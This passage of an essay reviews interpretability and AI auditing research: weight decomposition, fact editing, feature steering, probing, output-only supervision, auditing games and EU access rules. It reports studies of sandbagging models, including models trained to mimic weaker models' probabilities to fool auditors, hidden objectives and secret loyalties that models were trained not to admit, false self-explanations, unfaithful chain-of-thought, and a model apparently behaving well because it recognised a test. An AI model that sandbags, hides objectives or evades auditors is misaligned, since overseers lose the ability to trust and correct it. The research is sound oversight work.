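Hu and colleagues take a middle position. They advise researchers to treat their choice of element as a hypothesis and to look for whatever stays the same as conditions change. They cite research on language models in which an algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, even though the components that carried it out changed. If this is common, the elements that recur most reliably may be steps in an algorithm rather than the features or units that implement them. Williams and colleagues could accept this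 finding, since they deny only that it would make the algorithm more real than its components.

### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Some realists think that autoencoders look in the wrong place. Activations show what a network represents, but its weights do the computing, so the true parts of the network may be parts of its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method for finding such parts, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) developed it further. Both methods split the full list of weights into several lists of the same length, called components, which should meet three conditions:

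- *Faithfulness.* The components add up to the original weights.
- *Minimality.* The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- *Simplicity.* Each component uses as little computational machinery as possible.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* treats components that meet all three conditions as the network's mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter condition. For any input, removing any combination of the components that the network does not need, fully or partially, should not change the output much. During training, the method searches for the removals that change the output most. The paper applies it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

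These conditions should prevent features like "blue square". If each combination of colour and shape had its own component, the component for blue squares would need a full copy of the weights that deal with blue, because it would have to work when all the others were missing. The components for blue circles and blue triangles would need full copies too. Together they would contain three times the original weights for blue, which would violate faithfulness. Bushnaq and colleagues report that their components split less than the features of the activation-based methods they compared.

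In Network A, the weights into and out of h2, together with its bias, make no difference to the output unless both inputs are on. They therefore form a natural component, which the network needs for only one of the four input combinations. People who favour the count reading and people who favour the at-least-one reading can both accept this division and still disagree about what h1 stands for, because it shows only which weights work together. Deciding what h1 stands for would take further tests, and the answer would again depend on whether the tester rounds the output.

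Bushnaq and colleagues call components that meet their conditions strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but they add in a footnote that one must first accept the philosophical assumption that networks beyond toy examples have such mechanisms. They also ask what kind of description should be as short as possible, so weight decomposition still faces the problem of how to measure simplicity.

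To make their case with this method, realists would have to show that independent decompositions of a large model agree, even when researchers vary the settings and the exact conditions. If the decompositions agreed only under one set of conditions, Williams and colleagues could reply that the researchers had chosen those conditions for a purpose, such as editing the model safely, and that a different purpose might call for different components.

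## Whether knowing the elements lets one predict and control the system

Williams and colleagues hold that the right way to divide up a network depends on the purpose. If so, it matters whether knowing the parts serves that purpose. A decomposition could help people understand a network without helping them predict or change it, since people can achieve any one of these aims without the others.

### Three aims that can come apart

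Anyone with the weights can predict a language model's output probabilities by running it, without understanding how it works. If the computation is irreducible, there is no faster way. Understanding the model doesn't guarantee that one can predict its output, because someone who knew exactly why the network gives "all" a higher probability than "the" still could not tell which word the sampling routine would pick next.

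Control is also possible without understanding. Suppose a developer wants Network A, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is on, to output 1 when at least one is on. Only the output for both inputs on has to change, from 0 to 1. She can do this by fine-tuning the network, without knowing what any unit does. Network A has eight adjustable numbers: four weights into the hidden units, two biases (one of them zero) and two output weights. With a step size of 0.01, a single training step on that case changes all eight. The output weight of −2 becomes −1.98, the weights into h2 fall from 1 to 0.96, and the output rises from 0 to 0.40. The output for the inputs 0, 1 also drifts from 1 to 1.08, so she would need to train on the other cases too, to keep their outputs correct.

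Ratti uses "control" in a more demanding sense. He says that scientists have *epistemic control* over a tool to the extent that they can establish whether its behaviour meets the standards of their field and can trace how it produces its results. The developer would not have full control in this sense, because she can check the four outputs but can't trace how the network reaches them.

### One aim, two networks

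Someone who knows what h2 does can make the same change to Network A by hand. When both inputs are on, the network subtracts 2·h2 from its count of 2, which leaves 0. To get 1 instead, she changes the output weight on h2 from −2 to −1, so that the network subtracts only 1. She also knows in advance that the other three outputs will stay the same, because h2 is zero in those cases.

The same approach fails for Network B. In the last column of this table, a and b stand for any output weights she might choose:

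| x1, x2 | A: h1, h2 | A: h1 − h2 | B: h1, h2 | B: a·h1 + b·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | b |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | a |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both of Network B's hidden units are zero when both inputs are on, so the output is zero whatever the output weights are. Adding a bias to the output would not help, because it would raise the output by the same amount when both inputs are off. She has to make the change earlier in the network. If she sets the weight from x2 to h1 to 0 instead of −1, h1 becomes max(0, x1), which stands for "the first is on". The unit h2 still stands for "only the second is on", so h1 + h2 is 1 whenever at least one input is on.

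The first edit she might think of fails, but her knowledge of Network B still helps her understand why it fails and where to look for one that works.

However, knowing where a network does something does not determine where to change it. In Network A, she could leave h2 and its weight of −2 alone, double both weights into h1 and lower h1's bias from 0 to −1. For the four cases, h1 would then be 0, 1, 1 and 3, and subtracting 2·h2 would give 0, 1, 1 and 1. The network would still subtract 2 when both inputs are on, but the change to h1 would override the effect of that subtraction.

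### From finding information to knowing what it does

Nobody can read the role of a unit in a large model off the page like this, so researchers have to infer it from experiments. Hu and colleagues set out principles for such inferences, which distinguish several claims that are easy to confuse:

1. *Information is present.* Someone can recover it from the activations.
2. *The network uses the information.* Later parts of the computation depend on it.
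3. *A component is causally relevant.* Changing it changes the behaviour in question.
4. *The component has a particular causal role.* It performs a certain operation, such as counting.
5. *The components have a certain organisation.* Their roles depend on one another in a particular way.

A network can encode information that it does not need. Hu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. The same would be true of Network A if it had a third hidden unit that copied x1 and had an output weight of zero. Anyone could read x1 perfectly from that unit, but the unit would not affect the output.

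Researchers often look for information in a network with a *probe*, a small classifier that they train on the network's activations. Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily track how important the information is for the model's behaviour. Researchers who rank properties by probe accuracy might therefore misjudge how much the network uses them.

At the third step, removing a component can make it seem less relevant than it is, because the rest of the network may make up for the loss. Later parts of a language model, for example, partly make up for a missing attention head, an effect called *self-repair* that Rushing and Nanda studied in 2024. If Network A had two copies of h2 and subtracted twice the larger, removing either copy would change nothing. An experimenter who removed one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, even though removing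 both would stop the correction.

Hu and colleagues describe a mouse study that dealt with this kind of redundancy by comparing interventions. While a mouse waits to move, neurons in both halves of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half, its activity quickly returned to the earlier pattern. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Apparently either half could keep the plan going and restore it in the other, which no single intervention would have revealed.

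A person's aim determines how many of these claims she needs to establish. If she only wants to stop a behaviour, it may be enough to show that a component is causally relevant to it. To predict what else her edit will change, she needs to know more about the component's role and the components that depend on it.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Network A's extra edit and experiments on language models both suggest that the best place to change a behaviour may not be the place that normally produces it. Budding describes how Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model in 2022 so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edited model also generated text in which people pass the Brandenburg Gate on their way to the tower. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of a single layer, which they chose using *causal tracing*.

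Causal tracing begins with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model they studied, GPT-J, gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When researchers add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", this falls to 0.001. They then put back the original activations at one place in the network and measure how much of the lost probability returns. If it rose to 0.462, for example, the *tracing effect* would be

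(0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5

A large effect suggests that the activations at that place carry the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing a fact works better at the layers where causal tracing locates it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to replace each with a false one at various layers. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

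ROME worked so well that there was little variation for tracing to explain. On average, it achieved 99% of the possible increase in the false answer's probability at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The results were similar when they checked whether an edit carried over to rewordings of the prompt and left similar facts unchanged, as control requires.

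They attribute this to the way a model builds up information gradually over many layers, which lets an edit at one layer override what the others contribute. They conclude that using tracing to find where the model carries a fact is a different problem from choosing where best to edit it. They tested only two models, with short English prompts about simple facts, and warn that larger models may behave differently.

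The result also weakens the common argument that an interpretation of a network has identified the right element because editing that element worked. ROME searches for whatever change to a layer will produce the desired answer, so its success is weak evidence of what the layer did before the edit. An interchange intervention is better evidence because the researcher has to predict its result.

### Steering a model by its features

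Researchers can use a feature for control more directly by *steering*, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with ordinary methods on two of Google's Gemma models. In each test, they tried to make the model work each of 500 concepts into its answers to unrelated instructions. A second language model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently, and a zero on any of these made the overall score zero.

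They also tested how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text. A detection score of 1 means the method always ranks a text with the concept above one without it, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
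| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting, the best method for steering, needs no internal access. The probe was almost the best at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. Using labelled examples to choose autoencoder features greatly improved detection but not steering. So being able to read a concept from the activations gives little reason to expect that pushing on the same direction will control it. The model may still use the concept, since the direction that best separates two sets of texts may combine many of their differences, and the model may use only some of them.

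Stronger steering also made the models worse at following instructions. Of the methods that add a fixed direction, the one trained for both purposes achieved the best balance, but it had to be trained on examples of each concept. Autoencoders are appealing largely because they find features without such examples.

### Simple probes against autoencoders

Detection is useful in itself, for instance for spotting dangerous requests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoder features improve it. They trained probes for 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page, using a model's activations directly or a few selected autoencoder features. They expected the features to help most in difficult conditions, because a probe that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less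 likely to pick up accidental patterns.

To keep the comparison fair, they imagined a researcher who tries several kinds of probe and keeps the one that does best on a separate set of examples. When they added autoencoder probes to the options, the researcher chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding them did not improve average performance when there were few training examples or the classes were very unequal, and when examples were mislabelled, the autoencoder probes did worse than a simple probe. They also often did worse on eight tasks with changed test inputs, such as sentences in another language.

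Understanding the features helped in some of these cases. A probe for detecting the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and one for scientific equipment. Another language model ranked the features by relevance, using only their descriptions. On the changed inputs, a probe that used only the top-ranked feature had a detection score 0.024 higher than the probe that used all eight.

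Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025. They tested probes for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Autoencoder probes did worse than simple linear probes, which also needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority.

A linear probe requires access to a model's activations, but people can use one without knowing what its direction means. The two comparisons are therefore better evidence that access to a model's internals is useful than that understanding them is.

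### Poor tools or irrelevant elements?

Mechanists can reply that weak control may be the fault of the tools, since someone can understand a system and still lack the tools to control it. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatically generated descriptions of the autoencoder features, which often concern single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. If a feature responds to something other than what is described, its failure to steer the model as described is weak evidence about whether the model uses it.

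Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this reply with better descriptions. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each feature with the tag whose posts activated it most reliably, then steered a Gemma model with the matched features. On several websites, the results were about as good as those Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but worse than those for prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting an unusually hard standard because developers train these models to follow prompts.

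They had also filtered the features by their measured effect on the output, but leaving out this filter made only a modest difference. Features with a good description of when they are active therefore tended to have the effect the description suggests. This supports the reply, but Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags from each forum, whereas Wu and colleagues started with a fixed list of concepts. A developer who wants to change a particular behaviour may find that no feature matches it well.

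The probing results prompted a similar dispute in an online discussion of the Google DeepMind work. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better probes. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not whether autoencoders find the concepts a model uses. Neel Nanda, who took part in both probing studies, replied that he could have accepted slightly worse performance, but a large gap suggested to him that the autoencoders had missed the right concept or that "harmful intent" is not one of the model's own concepts. Another participant expanded on the second possibility, saying that a model might have a concept that almost always matches people's idea of harmful intent but differs in unusual cases. A feature for that concept would match people's labels less well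 but might better predict whether the model would refuse a request.

Marks sees more promise where people know which influence they want to remove but cannot collect data that isolate it. He and his colleagues used autoencoder features to stop a classifier of people's occupations from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. He thinks this weakens the evidence but not the argument, since there may be no such shortcut for a less obvious influence.

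Blaming poor tools becomes an excuse if mechanists do it after every failure, whatever the tools. For the explanation to carry weight, they must predict that better descriptions or directions will improve control. Results on steering partly support this prediction, but probing has produced less evidence for it. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* considers it reasonable to work towards more ambitious autoencoders but warns against treating hope for better ones as evidence that the current ones are good.

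Even with perfect tools, a failure to control a system is not always evidence that one has identified the wrong elements. Changing Network B's output weights never gives the desired result, although its hidden units are exactly the elements needed to explain its behavior. Hase and colleagues similarly found that a layer can carry a fact without being a better place to edit it than many other layers.

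### Predicting failures that tests miss

Knowledge of a model's elements has proved useful for predicting whether its answers will be right, whereas running the model shows only what it will answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used this knowledge to predict when a language model's answers would be wrong on unfamiliar kinds of input.

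One of their tasks was to say whether an item's price lies between two given amounts. Earlier research had found that a language model solves it with two intermediate variables, one for whether the price is above the lower amount and one for whether it is below the upper amount. When the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, the accuracy of the model they tested, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fell from 96% to 91%. To predict which answers were wrong, they worked in three steps:

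1. They ran the model on the new question and recorded the activations that should hold one of the variables.
2. They inserted these activations into runs on other questions that the model had answered correctly.
3. They checked whether the outputs of those runs changed as the known algorithm says they should. If they did, the model had probably used its usual method on the new question, so its answer was likely to be right.

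Given one right and one wrong answer, this method picked out the right one about 86% of the time, compared with about 63% for the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities of its first output tokens. Across ten such changes to the inputs of five tasks, the method scored nearly 14% higher on average than earlier methods and did best on eight of the ten. Confidence often did nearly as well on ordinary inputs, so the internal method was most useful on changed inputs, where a record of past tests would be least reliable.

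The advantage tended to be smaller where researchers knew less about how the model solves the task. When Huang and colleagues added distracting text to general-knowledge exam questions, their method scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for confidence. Some representations in early layers strongly affected the output but did not help predict errors, probably because the model computes them correctly even when its answer is wrong.

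This method detects likely errors one question at a time, after each question is asked. It doesn't predict which kinds of question will cause trouble, and Huang and colleagues chose changes they already knew would lower the model's accuracy. Knowing a specific flaw can make such predictions possible. Budding recounts a 2019 study by Lapuschkin and colleagues of an image classifier that recognised horses very well. They found that it relied on a watermark in all the training pictures of horses. The tests had missed the problem because the test pictures came from the same collection. Anyone who knows about the watermark can predict that the classifier will have trouble with horses photographed without it, and that it may label any picture with the watermark as a horse.

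The Jacobian lens experiments of 2026 come closest to predicting a language model's failure from its internal elements. Removing representations of words like "fake" sometimes brought out harmful behaviour, which suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. But removing representations can also damage a model, so the researchers would need to see the same behaviour in an unaltered model to be sure they had predicted a real failure. An audit for hidden objectives has the same problem if it relies on altering the model.

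## How much can be learned from outputs alone

Testing an unaltered model avoids this problem, but it shows only how the model responds to the inputs someone has tried. Networks A and B, for example, agree on all four combinations of 0 and 1 but not on other inputs:

| x1, x2 | Network A's output | Network B's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 0 | 0 | 2 |

An examiner who can choose her own inputs needs only one query to tell the networks apart, and a few dozen more would probably reveal the rule each one follows. Network B outputs the distance between its two inputs. Network A's output depends only on the sum of its inputs. For positive sums, it rises until the sum reaches 1 and then falls.

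Some internal differences do not affect any output. For instance, if someone doubled the value of h1 in Network A and halved its output weight, every output would stay the same. An examiner who only wants to predict outputs can ignore such differences. Her main difficulty is the number of possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of ten tokens, and a rule that fits the prompts she tried may fail on others.

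### A supervisor who sees only text

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) argues that a supervisor who sees only a model's text faces a limit that more training or larger models would not remove. Its example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model would report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't.

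They describe a model as a policy π(r | q), which gives the probability of each response r to a question q. The policy is honest with margin ε if it gives the right response with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where the right response is to decline when the question has no answer. Their first theorem is that no policy can be honest in both worlds if ε is below 0.5. The policy depends only on the question, so its probabilities are the same in both worlds. To be honest in both, it would have to report the conclusion and decline, each with a probability of at least 1 − ε. With ε at 0.1, these probabilities add up to at least 1.8, but the probabilities of different responses to the same question cannot add up to more than 1.

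This proof would hold even if the supervisor could read every activation, because the model itself has no information about which world it is in. Real models often have such information. If the study exists, the training data may mention it, and the weights would then differ from those of a model trained in world B. A model that can search for documents also gets information about the world when it answers.

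The second theorem is about such a model, and it depends on what the supervisor can check. She rewards responses, but can check one only if doing so takes no more resources than she has. Suppose a plausible answer about Dr. Yamamoto would take too many resources to check in either world. She then sees the same question and answer in both, with no result from a check, and has to give the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that the model cannot learn from her to answer in one world and decline in the other.

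The conclusion is too strong. Equal rewards do not guarantee equal changes to the weights, because a training step also depends on the documents the model has read, and these differ between the two worlds. In cases that are easier to check, a model might learn to decline whenever its documents don't mention the relevant study, and then do the same in cases nobody can check. Mason and Anand's theorem is about learning, but they also restrict it, awkwardly, to supervision during use, with a fixed budget per question, and exclude the slower checking that goes into preparing training data.

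They add that further judges would not help if each one sees only what the previous judge passes on. This is correct, but it assumes that no judge returns to the original answer or questions the model again. A real examiner could ask for the journal and the co-authors, or ask the same question twenty times and compare the answers. It remains true, more narrowly, that if two situations produce the same text under every question she can practically ask, she cannot tell from the text which one she is in.

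### What token probabilities add

Mason and Anand propose that developers release more than text, starting with the *entropy* of each token:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum covers all the tokens the model could write next. For "So long and thanks for", with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, the entropy is about 1.21. If the model gave "all" 0.95 and "the" 0.05, the entropy would be about 0.20. Training can easily teach a model to sound certain, but Mason and Anand argue that ordinary training cannot change the entropy without also affecting which of the model's answers are correct.

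The experiment put 200 questions to four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half of the questions had no correct answer, for example because they concerned invented people or diseases. A judge then chose a share of the answers to check, and the system replaced any fabrication it found with a refusal. The table gives the resulting accuracy. The row for random choice is calculated by assuming that checking a wrong answer always corrects it.

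| How the judge chooses | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.8% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| At random | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By length of answer | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Text may offer no guarantee, but in these tests it contained a good deal of evidence about which answers were correct. Entropy helped, but so did word count, which requires only the text. The models' stated confidence was also informative, though in the wrong direction, since it was highest when the answers were made up. It scored between 0.28 and 0.36 at detecting correct answers, where 0.5 is guessing. An examiner who knew this could trust the less confident answers more and score between 0.64 and 0.72, not far below the 0.757 for entropy.

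Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next word, not whether a claim is true. The models had low entropy when they invented citations, because a plausible reference is easy to write, while real citations were harder to produce. An honest refusal also has low entropy, so the measure becomes less useful as models learn to refuse. Outsiders can calculate entropy only if the developer releases the probabilities, which Mason and Anand say is rare for recent reasoning models.

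### Audits with different kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the best-known case against relying on outputs. The paper points out that an auditor who sees only a system's replies cannot study its parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, for example, she may not know whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked its answer. With the weights, she can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful reply more likely, instead of guessing. She can also train the model further to see whether it has abilities it does not normally show. Developers who know an output-only test in advance can train a model to pass it without correcting the underlying fault.

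These arguments show what each kind of access makes possible, but not how often it leads auditors to the right answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a contest between two teams at the UK AI Security Institute and partner organisations. One team prepared five language models for the other to audit. Two were *sandbaggers*, which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

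The auditing team had 160 person-hours to read answers, vary prompts and train probes on the activations. It judged one model out of five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. The probes worked better than the output-only methods, but the models' odd habits caused false alarms. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team judged two correctly, still slightly worse than chance. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

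The team that built the sandbaggers trained them to imitate a weaker model, and found that imitating its token probabilities as well as its words helped fool the auditors. Someone can therefore train a model to produce probabilities that mislead an examiner, just as they can with its words.

Marks and colleagues held another contest in 2025, in which three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was rewarded. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of a team's access from its skill or luck, and nobody can repeat the audit after learning the answer. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. The agent could chat with a model and use one other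 tool before making ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The three best tools were all output-only, in the sense that they read nothing but text:

- Letting the model continue raw text outside the format of a conversation raised success to 58.0%.
- Having the model write the user's next message raised it to 53.2%.
- Choosing the first words of the model's reply raised it to 51.6%.

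The second method exposed models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The models wrote messages in the voice of users who claimed to work there, which gave the agent a clue. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the internal tools helped.

Five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. The agent sometimes followed false leads from noisy tools and neglected questions that would have worked.

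The comparison also depends on how well each tool was prepared. The three successful methods used a helper model to write many varied prompts. Without it, they did no better than chat. They also require control over the format of the input, which ordinary chatbots don't usually give their users, so an auditor restricted to a public chat window usually has less access than these methods need.

### When a model explains itself

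An auditor can also simply ask a model why it made a decision. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, examined how much internal access adds when the answer is true, false or missing. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule about one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the copies learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation, and a third learned none. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and one further kind of evidence, and then had to predict other decisions:

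| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Influence of each fact on the output, traced through the network | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

When the model's explanations were true, asking the model worked best. When they were false or missing, only methods that traced each fact's influence gave a consistent advantage, of three to five points. Autoencoder features seemed to reflect the facts mentioned in the prompt rather than those the model used to decide.

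Even that advantage may not require internal access. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that used only the ten decisions and the assumption that the rule was a decision tree. It scored 78.5% on models with false explanations, almost as high as the best internal method. Knowing the kind of rule helped about as much as internal access, but an auditor of a commercial model would rarely know what kind to look for.

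They also prove a general limit on how much internal evidence can improve predictions:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information the internal evidence gives about the model's decision, beyond what the auditor can learn from the examples, the explanation and the new case. If I is 0.02 nats, the internal evidence can raise prediction accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the outputs already contain everything relevant, I is zero and internal access doesn't improve prediction, though it might still help someone explain or change the model.

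Researchers put the behaviour into all of these models. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines mistakes and oddities that models produced on their own. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers that a short computer function could return. When the researchers renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. The researchers found that the original names had caused the mistake by changing the prompt and reading the replies.

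They then asked an AI agent to predict whether such changes would alter a model's behaviour. Three tools that read activations gave it no advantage over the transcript alone. The tools' output usually included references to both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never to a causal link between them. The researchers had banned the agent from running the altered prompt or intervening on the activations, since either could have revealed the answer. Their result therefore counts against reading activations but not against experimenting on them, as Huang and colleagues did to predict errors on unfamiliar inputs.

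Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that affect the comparison. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method. In the models whose general abilities recovered most, the logit lens also improved most at revealing the hidden rule. This internal tool converts activations from a middle layer directly into scores for words. Some internal tools may therefore be better than *Pando* suggests. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning can also leave unusually clear traces in the activations, which would make internal tools look better than they are.

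### What written reasoning leaves out

The reasoning that a model writes before its answer can be part of the process that produces the answer, because the model takes that text as input while generating the rest. People often treat this reasoning as a view of the model's internal process. Claude 3.5 Haiku's incorrect account of how it added 36 and 59 is a different kind of evidence, because the model produced it after answering.

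Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is complete by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggested answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 12 reasoning models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers it had influenced. The rate was 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash. These figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. For OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, the rate was 81.0% when scored by one automated judge and 71.9% under a second procedure. The study appeared in March 2026, so it does not cover models released since then.

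A model can follow a suggested answer without writing down any steps, so tests that use hints may exaggerate how much the written reasoning omits in harder tasks. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites the MonitorBench benchmark, in which an influence was easier to detect when it shaped the intermediate reasoning than when it mainly affected the final answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) accordingly makes monitoring conditional on the model needing the written text for complex reasoning. Models that reason in activations instead of words would not meet this condition.

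A monitor does not always need a model's complete reasoning to catch a problem, and having it is not always enough. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of three open-weight models. In a task about security flaws, there was evidence that the models represented and used the relevant information, but a monitor that had the correct answer still did no better than always guessing the more common result. In a task with a hint from an authority, a monitor could tell which answers the hint had changed, although seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism. An auditor may thus detect a behaviour without being able to explain it, or miss it despite good evidence about the internals.

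Outsiders often cannot read a model's full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic's API can return the raw text, but OpenAI's returns only summaries. Google displays the full text in one of its consoles, but its API returns only a cryptographic signature.

### What examiners are allowed to see

European regulators can now demand more access than most outside assessors get. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 of the Act allows it to request access to a model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and to appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. The article does not mention weights or activations, so how much access the Commission gets in practice will depend on which technical means it requests.

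The reference to source code matters because companies had argued that access to it was unnecessary. Casper and colleagues report that Google, lobbying on a draft of the Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. The later benchmarks give it some support for certain tasks, but code is different from weights, and reading a neural network's code reveals little about what the network has learned.

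AI laboratories also made voluntary commitments in September 2026 on embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company. But an embedded evaluator who could only query the model would be no more able to apply the internal methods than one who worked elsewhere, though she might learn more about how the company trains and tests the model.

### The case against wider access

The main objection to giving outsiders internal access is that weights are easy to copy, and copies cannot be recalled. Someone who stole them could run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Training methods and data are also trade secrets, and an auditor may later work for a competitor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) therefore treats output-only access as the necessary minimum for an audit, and notes that it avoids some of the risks of stronger access. Output-only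 access also lets the auditor observe the behaviour that users will encounter, without having to interpret the system's inner workings.

The benchmarks make this objection stronger than it was in 2024. If an auditor with good prompting tools finds more hidden behaviours than one with access to activations, a developer can reasonably ask why it should risk a leak. But the benchmarks mostly concern behaviours that the right prompt can bring out. In the sandbagging contest, which was a harder case, the most effective method was to train the models, which output-only access does not allow.

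Developers can also give auditors internal access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the developer's machines but cannot copy the weights. This allows all the attacks, interpretability methods and fine-tuning on their list. It protects the weights better than it protects trade secrets, because auditors can remember what they learn about how a company trains its models. To protect trade secrets, companies would have to rely on confidentiality agreements and other legal safeguards, as companies in other industries already do with their auditors.
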